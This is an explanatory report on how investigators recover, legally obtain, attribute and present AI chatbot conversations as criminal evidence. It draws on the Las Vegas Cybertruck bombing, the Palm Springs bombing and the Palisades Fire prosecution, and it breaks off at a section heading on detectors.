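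Examiners also normally disconnect the phone from all networks first, which can prevent a chatbot conversation from being deleted remotely. Dakota State University (2023), in an early look at ChatGPT on phones, noted that clearing the history removed conversations from all of the user's devices. An isolated phone can't receive the command to delete them, but it also can't load a conversation that the app keeps only on the provider's servers.

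Someone who uses a chatbot through a web browser may leave no conversation file. The browser history would still show the site's address, the time of each visit and sometimes the title of a conversation. A phone may also keep the text of recent notifications, which can include the start of a reply. Investigators can use these fragments to work out which provider to approach, but the fragments rarely prove what the person asked.

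### What researchers have recovered

The most detailed recent phone study covers AI companion apps, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. For *Ex Machina*, Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) installed six of these apps, including Replika and Character.AI, on a virtual Google Pixel 8. They gave themselves root access (full administrative control of the phone), then copied the apps' files and recorded their network traffic.

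Some of the apps stored conversations in database files on the phone, and the researchers wrote a tool to read those files. Others kept conversations on remote servers, while the phone held the tokens that keep a user logged in. The researchers used these tokens to imitate the app's requests and download the conversations. One app encrypted its data, and the researchers worked out how to decrypt it.

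So an examiner can use a phone to reach conversations that aren't stored on it. But a warrant to search the phone doesn't necessarily cover data on a company's servers, and a conversation downloaded this way is only a copy of the provider's record.

The experiment also skipped gaining access to the phone, which is often the hardest step. The researchers controlled their virtual phone from the start, but police may never get the same access to a locked iPhone. The results are therefore closer to a best case than to what an examiner should expect from a seized phone.

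*Forensic and Privacy Analysis of LLM Mobile Apps* (2025), a blog summary of a study of three apps, reports that ChatGPT stored conversation history in plain text on both Android and iOS, and that Microsoft's Copilot did much the same. If this was also true of the ChatGPT version on Livelsberger's iPhone, the police laboratory could have read his questions from the phone's files without OpenAI's help. But developers can change how an app stores data with any update, so the finding makes this account of the Las Vegas case more plausible without confirming it.

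Computers are a different problem. Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, a preprint, played both suspect and investigator on a single Windows 11 machine. As the suspect, they asked ChatGPT for a phishing email (a fake message designed to steal a password), among other things, and later removed the application. As investigators, they then looked for traces in several places:

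- The computer's working memory contained text of the email that ChatGPT had written, both before and after they removed the application, in a test where they did not restart the machine.
- The Windows registry, a database of settings, still showed that the application had been installed and where its files had been. These traces survived a shutdown, but they reveal that someone had ChatGPT, not what they asked it.
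- A recording of network traffic showed the computer contacting ChatGPT's servers, but only while the recording was running. It can't reconstruct earlier use.
- A data export from the ChatGPT account contained prompts, times and user information. This is a copy of the provider's records, and getting it requires access to the account.

The researchers say they could recover chats "even after deletion", but their results mostly describe deleting the application rather than a conversation inside ChatGPT. They also claim to have recovered prompts from the hard drive, but they present only file paths and a timeline from it. They did not test an encrypted drive, which examiners will often face.

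The best result, the text found in memory, would help officers who find a suspect's computer still running and copy its memory before switching it off. It would probably not have helped in Palm Springs, because Bartkus's conversation about explosives was almost four months old by the time officers searched his home.

Other studies cover more systems. *Conversational AI forensics* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for collecting traces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. *Forensic Investigations in the Age of AI* (2025) describes another staged crime, in which ChatGPT was used on a Windows computer and an Android phone. When an AI model runs on the user's own computer, there may be no provider to ask for records, but *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) argues that the programs that run these models may leave traces much as web browsers do.

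Much of this work involves staged use on machines the researchers controlled. It provides good evidence of what can survive on a device but little indication of how often police will find it.

### What the provider has

A provider usually has a good deal of information about an account besides its conversations. According to OpenAI's *Privacy policy*, the company collects a user's name, contact information, date of birth, account credentials, payment information and transaction history. The name may be false, but investigators can often trace a payment card or phone number to a real person.

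Providers also record logins and the network addresses they came from. An internet company can often match such an address to a customer, which ties a session to a household but doesn't show who was typing. If Bartkus and Park had both used a chatbot over the home internet connection in Twentynine Palms, their sessions would probably have had the same network address.

OpenAI tells investigators that its response to a warrant includes text and files that went into or came out of its services (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*). That would include photographs a user uploaded and images ChatGPT generated.

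A provider may also have a record of which model version gave each answer and of any flag its safety systems attached to the exchange. None of this is public for either bombing.

The provider's records cover every device on which someone used the account, but only that company's service. Investigators have to find traces of other chatbots on the devices.

Devices also hold records of what else the owner was doing around the time of the conversation. If the owner texted a relative between two questions to a chatbot, it is much harder to argue that someone else had the phone. A screenshot of an answer, or a shopping list copied from one, would be evidence of the user's reliance on the chatbot that the provider could not supply.

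### The legal routes to a provider's records

Most of the US rules come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act limits when companies that carry or store people's communications may disclose them to the government, and sets out how the government can compel disclosure. It distinguishes content, meaning what people write and receive, from other records about them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, counts both prompts and responses as content.

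Investigators often start with a preservation request, because the provider might delete the data before they finish the later steps. No judge has to approve the request. For 90 days, the provider keeps a copy of the data it already has, but doesn't hand anything over yet. Investigators can extend this period by another 90 days. OpenAI (2026) accepts these requests under its policy on government demands for user data, and warns that it may not retain the records without one.

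A subpoena is a formal demand that an investigator can usually issue without a judge's approval. It gets basic subscriber information, such as a name, address, phone number, session times, network addresses and means of payment. If police found an email address on a suspect's phone, they could use a subpoena to learn whether it belonged to a ChatGPT account and when someone had used that account.

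A court order under the Act lets investigators obtain additional non-content records, such as more detailed logs of account activity. To get one, they must give a judge specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause.

OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses conversations. A judge can issue a warrant even if the suspect is dead, but must find probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime. After both bombings, investigators had good reason to read the dead suspect's messages because they still had to find out whether anybody had helped him.

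A safety flag looks like a technical record, but if it marks a conversation as being about explosives, it also reveals what the user wrote about. A court might well treat the flag as content, so a careful investigator would ask for safety flags in the warrant.

An emergency disclosure needs none of these steps. The Act allows a provider to hand over data, including content, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Police can't force a provider to make an emergency disclosure. OpenAI asks police to describe the emergency, show why there isn't time for ordinary legal process, and explain how the data would avert the harm. Once a bomber is dead, police would need to point to a continuing danger, such as an accomplice or a second bomb.

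OpenAI also requires a request to identify the account "unambiguously". An email address or phone number would usually be enough, but a common name would not. Investigators who can open a suspect's phone may find the login they need for the request.

Livelsberger's posting to Germany complicates the question of how police got his records, because OpenAI serves users who live in the European Economic Area through an Irish subsidiary. This arrangement was already in the policy it published before the attack (OpenAI, 2024). Under the current policy, police outside Ireland normally have to request the subsidiary's data through diplomatic or other government channels, which can take months. But the subsidiary may respond directly to foreign legal process in some cases, and may also disclose data in an emergency. Nobody has said which company served Livelsberger's account, and an American soldier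 could easily have opened it in the United States. If it was the Irish subsidiary, American police could hardly have got his questions through government channels by 7 January. A direct response from the subsidiary, an emergency disclosure or the copy from his phone would probably have been quicker.

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

Congress wrote the Act in 1986 for two kinds of business. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. A company like OpenAI seems to do both, and lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably fall under both definitions.

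The main doubt is whether talking to a machine counts as communication. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, argue that it does, because Congress did not require a second person. In their view, uploading data for a computer to process is an electronic communication, and an AI prompt is the content of that communication.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that for more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as content. She sees no reason to treat a chatbot's prompts or answers differently.

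The federal government appears to agree. When a federal agent applied for a warrant for ChatGPT data in Maine in 2025, he cited the Act's provisions on both kinds of service. Pfefferkorn cautions that the agent may have reused the wording of his last application for someone's email. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but the warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

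The case for coverage is fairly strong, but it rests on commentators' arguments and government practice. Pfefferkorn notes that the chatbots became popular before courts had a chance to apply the Act's definitions to them.

Pell and Salgado point out that even if the Act applies, under some readings the government does not need a warrant for content that is more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened. The age rule probably would not have mattered in the bombing cases, because Livelsberger's questions were five days old when he died and Bartkus's were about 115 days old.

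People generally read a chatbot's answer as it appears, so nearly every answer would count as "already opened" under the other exception. If a court accepted this interpretation, the government could obtain most chatbot conversations without showing probable cause.

The Constitution might still require a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that it requires one for emails stored with a provider. Pfefferkorn says that insisting on warrants, as OpenAI does, has been standard for technology companies since then. But the Supreme Court has held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a bank. In 2018 it declined to extend this rule to phone location records. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that federal courts had apparently not decided which approach applies to chatbot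 histories.

For now, much depends on the companies' policies. OpenAI promises to demand a warrant before disclosing the content of conversations. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous, because it refers to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant" and doesn't clearly require a warrant for conversations.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests. The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, newer totals from its *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic's report for late 2025. Numbers in brackets show how many requests led to disclosure. OpenAI's page doesn't give this number for 2026.

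| Provider and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024, just before the Las Vegas attack, and 794 in the first half of 2026, about eleven times as many. Both numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT.

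In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests. Content requests must meet a higher legal standard, so investigators may prepare them more carefully, but the figures don't show why requests failed. Emergency requests look much less dependable, since only one of ten in that period produced any data.

Anthropic also received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025, more than three times the number of content requests. They covered 29 accounts. Some investigators may have returned with a warrant after December, and others may have found that they didn't need the data.

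These reports give little indication of how often chatbot records turn up in investigations, because they leave out every conversation that police read on a suspect's phone, as they did in the vandalism case.

### The first publicly known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

The Maine warrant mentioned above became public in October 2025, when Thomas Brewster reported on it for Forbes in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (2025). He wrote that federal agents had struggled for a year to identify the person behind a child exploitation site on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*.

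An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the site's administrator. The administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT, and he shared some of his prompts and ChatGPT's replies. The exchanges had nothing to do with the crimes. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*.

The agents knew what the man had typed, but not his name. In September 2025 they obtained a warrant that described the account by its contents. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant specified the Sherlock Holmes prompt, dated it to about 18 April 2025, and used ChatGPT's responses to narrow the description. It ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, credentials, session histories, network addresses and other identifying information for that month. Pfefferkorn, citing Brewster, writes that the warrant also covered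 payment data and the user's other conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI apparently complied by providing an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government has since arrested a suspect, but the arrest alone doesn't show that the spreadsheet identified him.

In Las Vegas, OpenAI used a name to find the questions that person had asked. The Maine warrant was a reverse search, though an unusually narrow one, because OpenAI started with a question and presumably found the account that had asked it. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely, since the warrant sought an account that had entered a particular prompt and received two particular, lengthy replies. A prompt about a common subject would match far more people.

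OpenAI could evidently find an account from the text of a conversation. If examiners in an ordinary investigation recover part of a chat from a damaged phone but no login, that text may be enough to satisfy OpenAI's requirement that police identify the account.

### What a complete request should ask for

OpenAI provides only the data that the legal process specifies, and it expects a request to name the categories of records and the period they cover. An investigator who asks for "messages about explosives" may therefore receive only part of a conversation, and the missing messages could change its meaning.

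Investigators should request whole conversations from a defined period, including ChatGPT's answers. The Las Vegas slides leave out the answers, so a reader can't tell which questions ChatGPT refused. Surrounding conversations matter too, because questions about ammunition look less suspicious if the same user spent the previous week asking about a hunting trip.

ChatGPT lets users edit a question or generate a new answer to it, so one conversation can have several branches, and the screen shows only one at a time. A request for whole conversations should cover every branch, uploaded and generated files, and any deleted conversations that the provider still has, with the time each was deleted.

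Investigators need to know which time zone each timestamp uses. Many servers use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is seven hours ahead of Colorado in winter. A question typed in Colorado at 6 p.m. on 27 December would appear in a UTC log as 1 a.m. on 28 December, the day Livelsberger picked up the truck and recorded buying explosive material. An investigator who overlooked the difference could wrongly conclude that the question came after the purchase.

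Investigators need the model version and settings to interpret the answers. Companies update their chatbots frequently, so without the version nobody can be sure that they are rerunning the questions on the same system. Relevant settings include any standing instructions from the user, whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, and whether it could search the web. If web search was on, investigators should also request a list of the pages the chatbot consulted, since an answer copied from a public page is weaker evidence of uplift than one the user couldn't easily have found.

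The request should also cover safety flags, refusals and warnings, the time of each, and whether an employee reviewed the conversation. Investigators could then check which of Livelsberger's questions prompted the warnings OpenAI described, and whether he kept asking afterwards.

Investigators should also request login times, network addresses and device details for the same period. These records help connect the account to a person, though they may not prove the connection in court.

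Finally, investigators have to send preservation requests to every company that holds part of the record. If the unnamed application in the Palm Springs case sent Bartkus's questions to another company's model, the app's developer might have had his account details while the other company had the model version and safety flags.

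## Proving that a chat record is genuine and whose it is

Even a complete set of records from a provider shows only how an account was used. OpenAI's logs show that somebody using Matthew Livelsberger's account asked about explosives on 27 December 2024. Police needed evidence from outside the logs to say that Livelsberger himself asked. Because Livelsberger was dead, no defence lawyer ever challenged that evidence.

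Jonathan Rinderknecht was alive to contest his ChatGPT records. Federal prosecutors accused him of lighting a brush fire above Los Angeles just after midnight on 1 January 2025, about eight and a half hours before the Las Vegas explosion. Firefighters suppressed it, but prosecutors say it kept smouldering underground and flared up on 7 January as the Palisades Fire. That fire killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,800 structures, according to CBS News' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case*. Two juries heard evidence from his ChatGPT account in 2026, and the second convicted him after the first deadlocked.

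### A question typed during a 911 call

An ATF agent described the ChatGPT evidence in an affidavit attached to the *Criminal Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025). Rinderknecht, who was driving for Uber that night, dropped off a passenger and walked up to a hilltop clearing. A camera picked up the fire at 12:12 a.m. He tried to call 911 several times before a call connected at about 12:17. During that call he typed into the ChatGPT app on his iPhone: "Are you at fault if a fire is lift [sic] because of your cigarettes". ChatGPT answered "Yes" and added an explanation, which the affidavit doesn't reproduce.

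Rinderknecht's ChatGPT query was unusually easy to attribute because he was recording his phone's screen. The three-minute recording captured the failed calls, the call that reached the 911 operator and the question to ChatGPT, so the person talking to the operator was almost certainly the person typing. The phone carrier's location data put the phone near the bottom of the trail during the call, and cameras at nearby houses filmed him driving away about three minutes later.

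The affidavit doesn't explain how investigators got his other ChatGPT prompts. América TeVé's *Declaran juicio nulo tras punto muerto del jurado*, a report on the first trial, says prosecutors introduced digital records from his phone, his email, Uber, OpenAI and social media accounts, so they evidently had both his phone and OpenAI as sources. The coverage doesn't specify what legal process OpenAI received, though the company's policy would normally require a warrant for conversations.

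### Connecting an account to a person

Investigators rarely have a screen recording. They usually have to combine several weaker connections between the account and the suspect.

**Possession of the device** is the most obvious evidence of who wrote a chat. If a phone was in the suspect's pocket and opens with his fingerprint, a stranger probably didn't use it. But having the phone on the day police seized it is only indirect evidence that he used it on an earlier day. Police recovered Livelsberger's phones five days after he asked his questions. Records of when a phone was unlocked can help show who was using it on the earlier day, unless somebody else also knew the passcode.

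ChatGPT can show the same conversation on every device logged in to the account, so a conversation on a suspect's phone may have been typed on another device. An examiner has to check the phone's own activity, or the provider's record of the session, to learn which device sent the question.

**Login and network data** can show which device or internet connection the user had, and **location data** can then place the device near the suspect. In the Rinderknecht case, investigators also asked phone companies which other phones had been near the clearing. T-Mobile and AT&T data showed none, but Verizon no longer had its data for that night. The search would have missed anyone with a Verizon phone or no phone. Better evidence came from video, which showed only one person using the trail before the fire, and from Rinderknecht, who said he had seen nobody else.

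**Personal details** in a chat can be strong evidence of who wrote it if few people know them. On 1 November 2024, the user of Rinderknecht's account told ChatGPT that he was 28 and had burned his Bible. Rinderknecht was 29 when agents arrested him in October 2025, which is consistent with the stated age. He had also written to a relative on 30 August 2024 that he had burned his Bible, something an intruder in the account would have been unlikely to know.

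Such details are much better evidence when they come from the user's prompts than from the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot can draw on earlier conversations, it may mention the owner's job or family to anyone who uses the account.

A person's actions can also help link them to a chat record. Livelsberger bought explosive material the day after the questions were asked, which supports the claim that he asked them. The match is more convincing when the questions are specific. Many people buy fireworks in late December, but few of them have asked a chatbot the day before about explosives and a phone they can activate anonymously.

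### Shared accounts and borrowed phones

All of these connections weaken when two people share an account. If a couple pays for one ChatGPT subscription, the name, payment card and home network address are the same whichever of them is typing. A family tablet that stays logged in causes the same problem, even if nobody shared a password.

A borrowed phone can be even more misleading. If the owner unlocks it and hands it to a friend, the unlocking record, the location and the account all point to the owner. Investigators then have to rely on the content of the conversation, witnesses, cameras, or other activity on the phone at the time.

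Press reports conflict about who used the chatbot in the Palm Springs case. Guy Bartkus and Daniel Park spent two weeks in the same house, so investigators would have needed more than the account name and home network address to show which of them had a conversation during that time.

A suspect can exploit these gaps, but merely suggesting that "someone else could have typed it" may not be convincing. If the messages contain his private details and fit his movements, that other person would have needed his phone, his knowledge and a reason to imitate him.

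### Getting the record before a jury

Courts can apply the Federal Rules of Evidence to AI chat logs, since the rules already cover messages, business records and computer output. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) says that no established rules standardise the admissibility of AI chat records, but this is true only of rules written specifically for chatbots.

The prosecutor has to authenticate the record, which means showing that it is what he says it is. Rule 901(a), as quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), requires "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is. This standard is low because the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the record genuine. The jury can still decide that it isn't.

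A prosecutor can easily support a claim that a chat record came from OpenAI's servers, but to claim that the defendant wrote the messages, he also needs evidence about the author. A federal appeals court drew this distinction in *United States v. Browne* (2016), which concerned Facebook chats from an account in a false name. Facebook had certified the records, but the court held that the certificate couldn't establish that Browne had written the messages. It upheld his conviction because other evidence, including testimony from people he had messaged and then met, connected him to the account.

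Rule 902 allows certificates to replace some live testimony. Rule 902(11) covers business records, Rule 902(13) covers the output of an electronic process, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device. For a copied phone, an examiner would normally certify that the copy and the original have the same hash, a short code that is computed from the data and changes if the data does. With a certificate, an OpenAI engineer may not have to testify in court, but the certificate doesn't identify the person who typed the questions.

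A screenshot is weaker evidence than a certified log or a forensic copy because it is easy to fake. According to EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence*, a Florida woman spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. Investigators can check the phone's copy of a conversation against the provider's, as long as the phone's copy wasn't downloaded from the provider during the examination.

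Defendants can't cast doubt on a record merely by pointing out that forgery is possible. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily a text can be faked. The defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, drafts changes to the federal evidence rules and has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party alleging an AI fake would first have to present evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not proposed adopting the rule, partly because so few cases have come up. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) cites a survey in which only 15 of 931 judges had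 reported a deepfake challenge.

### Whose statement is it?

Even an authentic chat record can be subject to the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of an out-of-court statement to prove that what it says is true. Each part of the record needs its own analysis.

Rule 803(6), the business records exception, can cover entries that a company routinely makes and keeps, such as account and payment records. Courts often treat times that a computer logs automatically as not being hearsay, since no person made the statement. The exception doesn't make the user's messages true, because OpenAI can accurately record a false statement.

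Prosecutors can use a living defendant's messages more simply, under Rule 801(d)(2), which lets them offer his own statements against him. Many prompts don't need that rule, since a question usually doesn't assert anything. Rinderknecht's question about cigarettes matters because he asked it, whether or not it implies anything true about how the fire started.

Park's case would have been more complicated because the messages came from Bartkus, so prosecutors couldn't have introduced them as Park's own statements. They might have argued that the messages were questions, that they showed Bartkus's intentions, or that Bartkus wrote them to further a conspiracy with Park. Park died before a judge had to rule on these arguments.

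The rules are least settled for the chatbot's answers. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because hearsay law relies on cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. But that leaves open how a court should keep a wrong answer from misleading the jury.

Whether a chatbot's answer needs to be accurate depends on why a party wants the jury to see it. If prosecutors use ChatGPT's "Yes" to show what Rinderknecht read on his screen, it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT was right about the law. The same is true of the reply in the Palm Springs case that encouraged a line of testing. If prosecutors instead used a chatbot's answer to prove that a certain device would have worked, they would be relying on the chatbot as an explosives expert, and its accuracy would matter a great deal.

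Some defendants have also tried to keep their chats out by claiming attorney-client privilege. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff rejected this claim in *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York. FBI agents had used a search warrant to seize records of Bradley Heppner's conversations with an AI tool, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots, Privilege, And Pitfalls*. Heppner had discussed his legal strategy with it after learning he was under investigation. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) reports that the tool was Claude, and that Rakoff ruled that the conversations were not confidential and that no lawyer had directed them. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, but Rakoff's reasoning would make it hard to claim privilege for a question like Rinderknecht's.

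### Proposed Rule 707

Furman's committee has drafted a rule for AI output that a party uses much like an expert's opinion. An expert who relies on AI has to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, but a party might avoid those requirements by putting the AI's output directly before the jury. Proposed Rule 707 would apply similar requirements to the output itself.

The version the committee published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence". The American Association for Justice objected that this wording could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence" and require both an expert in ordinary cases and notice to the other side. It then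 decided not to advance the revised rule without further study.

Invited experts at a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", Baker Botts reported. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Even if the committee revives it, it could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

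The rule would probably make little difference to most chat logs in criminal cases, because a prosecutor normally wants to show what a defendant asked and read, not to use the chatbot's answers as expert evidence. The original draft might have mattered more for the phone location data in the Rinderknecht case, if a court had read it as broadly as its critics feared.

### Prompts without their conversations

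Rinderknecht's prompts also show how an authentic record can mislead. América TeVé reports that investigators reviewed thousands of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he used several times a week as a diary. The number probably counts individual exchanges, since ChatGPT had been public for little more than two years by the time of the fire. The affidavit quotes three prompts, all involving fire. A reader who sees only those three can't tell whether he was obsessed with fire or brought it up just three times in years of messages.

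In July 2024, Rinderknecht asked for a dystopian painting. News reports have described the result as a burning forest or a burning city, but the full prompt is mostly about wealth. It describes a burning forest on one side, people fleeing from it, and a huge crowd of poor people trying to get through a gate marked with a dollar sign. Behind the gate, the rich laugh and dance while they watch the world burn. Prosecutors could connect this to a motive, since they said Rinderknecht was angry at the rich and the fire began above a wealthy neighbourhood. But the image also resembles ordinary political art, and he requested it almost six months before the fire.

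Judge Anne Hwang barred prosecutors from showing the images at the first trial, according to the Associated Press' *Judge bars certain evidence from the trial of the man accused* (2026). Defence lawyer Steve Haney had called them "very, very prejudicial" and said prosecutors took them out of context. The report doesn't give the judge's reason, but the basis would usually be Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

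The Bible prompt is good evidence that the account was Rinderknecht's, because it matches his message to a relative. It does little to show that he would set fire to a hillside. He wrote that burning the book made him feel "liberated", which sounds at least as much like a remark about religion as one about fire.

Even the cigarette question has two possible explanations. The ATF agent believed that Rinderknecht was creating evidence for an innocent explanation, and investigators had ruled out smoking as the cause. The screen recording makes the agent's view more plausible, since most people don't record themselves asking for legal information. But a frightened smoker who didn't know how the fire had started might have asked the same thing and wanted proof that he had tried to call for help. Rinderknecht gave conflicting answers about whether he had smoked on the hill that night. The rest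 of the conversation and evidence of whether he often recorded his screen could help show which explanation is right.

Paraphrases can slant the question further. In the original, he asks whether "you" are at fault and names no particular fire. NBC Palm Springs' *Digital Breadcrumbs* reports that he asked whether such a fire would be his "fault". Thubron (2026), in *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs to try to link him*, says he asked about a fire caused by "his fallen cigarette", wording that is close to an admission.

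The evidence rules partly remedy this. If prosecutors introduce part of a conversation, Rule 106 lets the defence demand any other part that the jury should in fairness consider with it. Since 2023 the rule has allowed this even when the added part would otherwise be hearsay. But the defence must have the full conversation and find the relevant passage among thousands. In Las Vegas, police chose which questions to put on the slides, and nobody could make them show more.

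### From a press conference to a verdict

Police don't have to meet any standard of proof at a press conference, where no judge checks their claims and nobody cross-examines the sheriff. They may still be careful, and the Las Vegas police seem to have been right that Livelsberger used ChatGPT.

A criminal complaint requires probable cause, meaning roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the suspect committed the crime. A judge reads the government's affidavit without hearing from the defence. The ATF agent wrote that his affidavit was meant to show "merely" probable cause and reported statements "in substance and in part only". The affidavit about Bartkus's chatbot use had the same limited purpose. A grand jury indictment also requires only probable cause. In Rinderknecht's case, the grand jury added two charges to the one in the complaint (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District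 of California, *Federal Grand Jury Indicts Former L.A. Resident Charged with Starting Palisades Fire*).

To win a conviction, prosecutors must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The first jury deadlocked in June 2026 after eight days of testimony and 13 hours of deliberation, with ten jurors favouring acquittal and two favouring conviction. Insurance Journal's *LA Palisades Fire Jury Fails to Reach Verdict in Arson Trial* (2026) reports that Haney had argued that no eyewitness saw Rinderknecht light the fire and that his 911 calls were those of a concerned citizen. In the published coverage, Haney disputed what the ChatGPT messages meant but did not dispute who had typed them.

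At least one juror said the logs didn't prove anything, Thubron reports, and that she talked to ChatGPT all the time herself. She was angry that prosecutors had presented the defendant's use of it as a character flaw. She was one of twelve, but prosecutors who rely on a defendant's chatbot logs may increasingly face jurors who also talk to chatbots regularly.

For the retrial, prosecutors dropped one charge and relied more on location data and fire experts than on Rinderknecht's anger at the rich, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*. They kept the cigarette question and argued that it and the emergency calls were part of an alibi he was building. Haney told jurors that the angry texts were "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act". The jury convicted Rinderknecht on both remaining counts on 20 November 2026. He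 faces 5 to 40 years in prison, and Judge Hwang set sentencing for 17 March 2027.

The jury could have convicted the defendant without accepting the prosecution's reading of the ChatGPT question. Jurors have to be sure of the elements of the crime, not of every piece of evidence, and the verdict doesn't list what persuaded them. They could have relied on the location data and his false account of where he first saw the fire, even if they thought the question about cigarettes was sincere.

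## Why textual fingerprints played no visible part

At Rinderknecht's trials, records showed that ChatGPT had written the answer "Yes", so nobody had to infer this from its style. One word would have been far too little to analyse anyway. Investigators of the two bombings were in a similar position. They had questions that the attackers had typed, but any method of recognising AI output needs some of that output.

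A statistical detector estimates whether an AI model wrote a passage, and a stylistic comparison tries to establish which model. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider builds into its chatbot's wording to make the text recognisable later. A procedural fingerprint, such as a copied error, lies in the content of instructions, so it can survive even if someone rewrites every sentence.

| Method | What the analyst needs | What a positive result supports |
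|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | Running text, preferably several hundred words | A model probably wrote or rewrote it |
| Stylistic comparison | Running text, and knowledge of how the candidate models write | It probably came from a certain company's models |
| Watermark check | Text close to its original wording, from a provider that marks its output, and a way to read the mark | That provider's model was probably involved |
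| Procedural comparison | Written instructions, or a reconstruction of what someone did, and a wide collection of other possible sources | The instructions may share a source with a chatbot's answer |

### What there was to analyse

Livelsberger wrote the questions that police showed in Las Vegas, so even a perfect detector would have classed them as human writing and given police no evidence of ChatGPT use. According to the Associated Press story in CP24's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* (2025), the AI finding came from a review of his searches through ChatGPT. Anyone reading the chatbot's answers in a log would already have known that they were AI-written.

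Livelsberger's next actions left even less to analyse, because a purchase record shows what he bought and when, but not the wording that led him to buy it.

Livelsberger left other writings, including the manifesto, two letters, a journal and the email to Sam Shoemate. No official appears to have attributed any of them to AI. In Fox News' *Las Vegas police, FBI verify Cybertruck explosion subject's email to podcaster*, the FBI's Spencer Evans said investigators knew that Livelsberger had sent the email but had not verified its contents. Confirming the sender does not rule out that a chatbot drafted the email, though nothing public suggests that one did.

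Bartkus left a written manifesto and a 30-minute audio recording, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Long Beach Post reported that authorities had not, early on, publicly confirmed which person made the recording. Researchers at GNET (2025), a network that studies extremists' use of technology, examined the bomber's website and treated the text as his own. They found its banner quasi-ironic and "overly informal", and thought it was probably meant for insiders. That style suggests a human writer but doesn't prove it, because a chatbot can write informally on request.

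A textual fingerprint might have mattered most, in either case, for the handwritten notes that agents reportedly found at Park's house, because someone could have copied them from a screen. But the FBI seems to have had at least some of the chatbot's replies, and comparing the notes with those replies line by line would give much better evidence than a detector's score. No public account describes such a comparison.

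Even a sound attribution of one of the manifestos to AI would have shown only that a bomber had help explaining his motives, while the authorities claimed that he had asked AI about explosives. According to *FALC* (2026), a proposed model for AI forensics, investigations of crimes committed with AI tools will depend on the user's actions, interactions with the system, and intent. A chat log bears directly on all three.

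### How well detectors work

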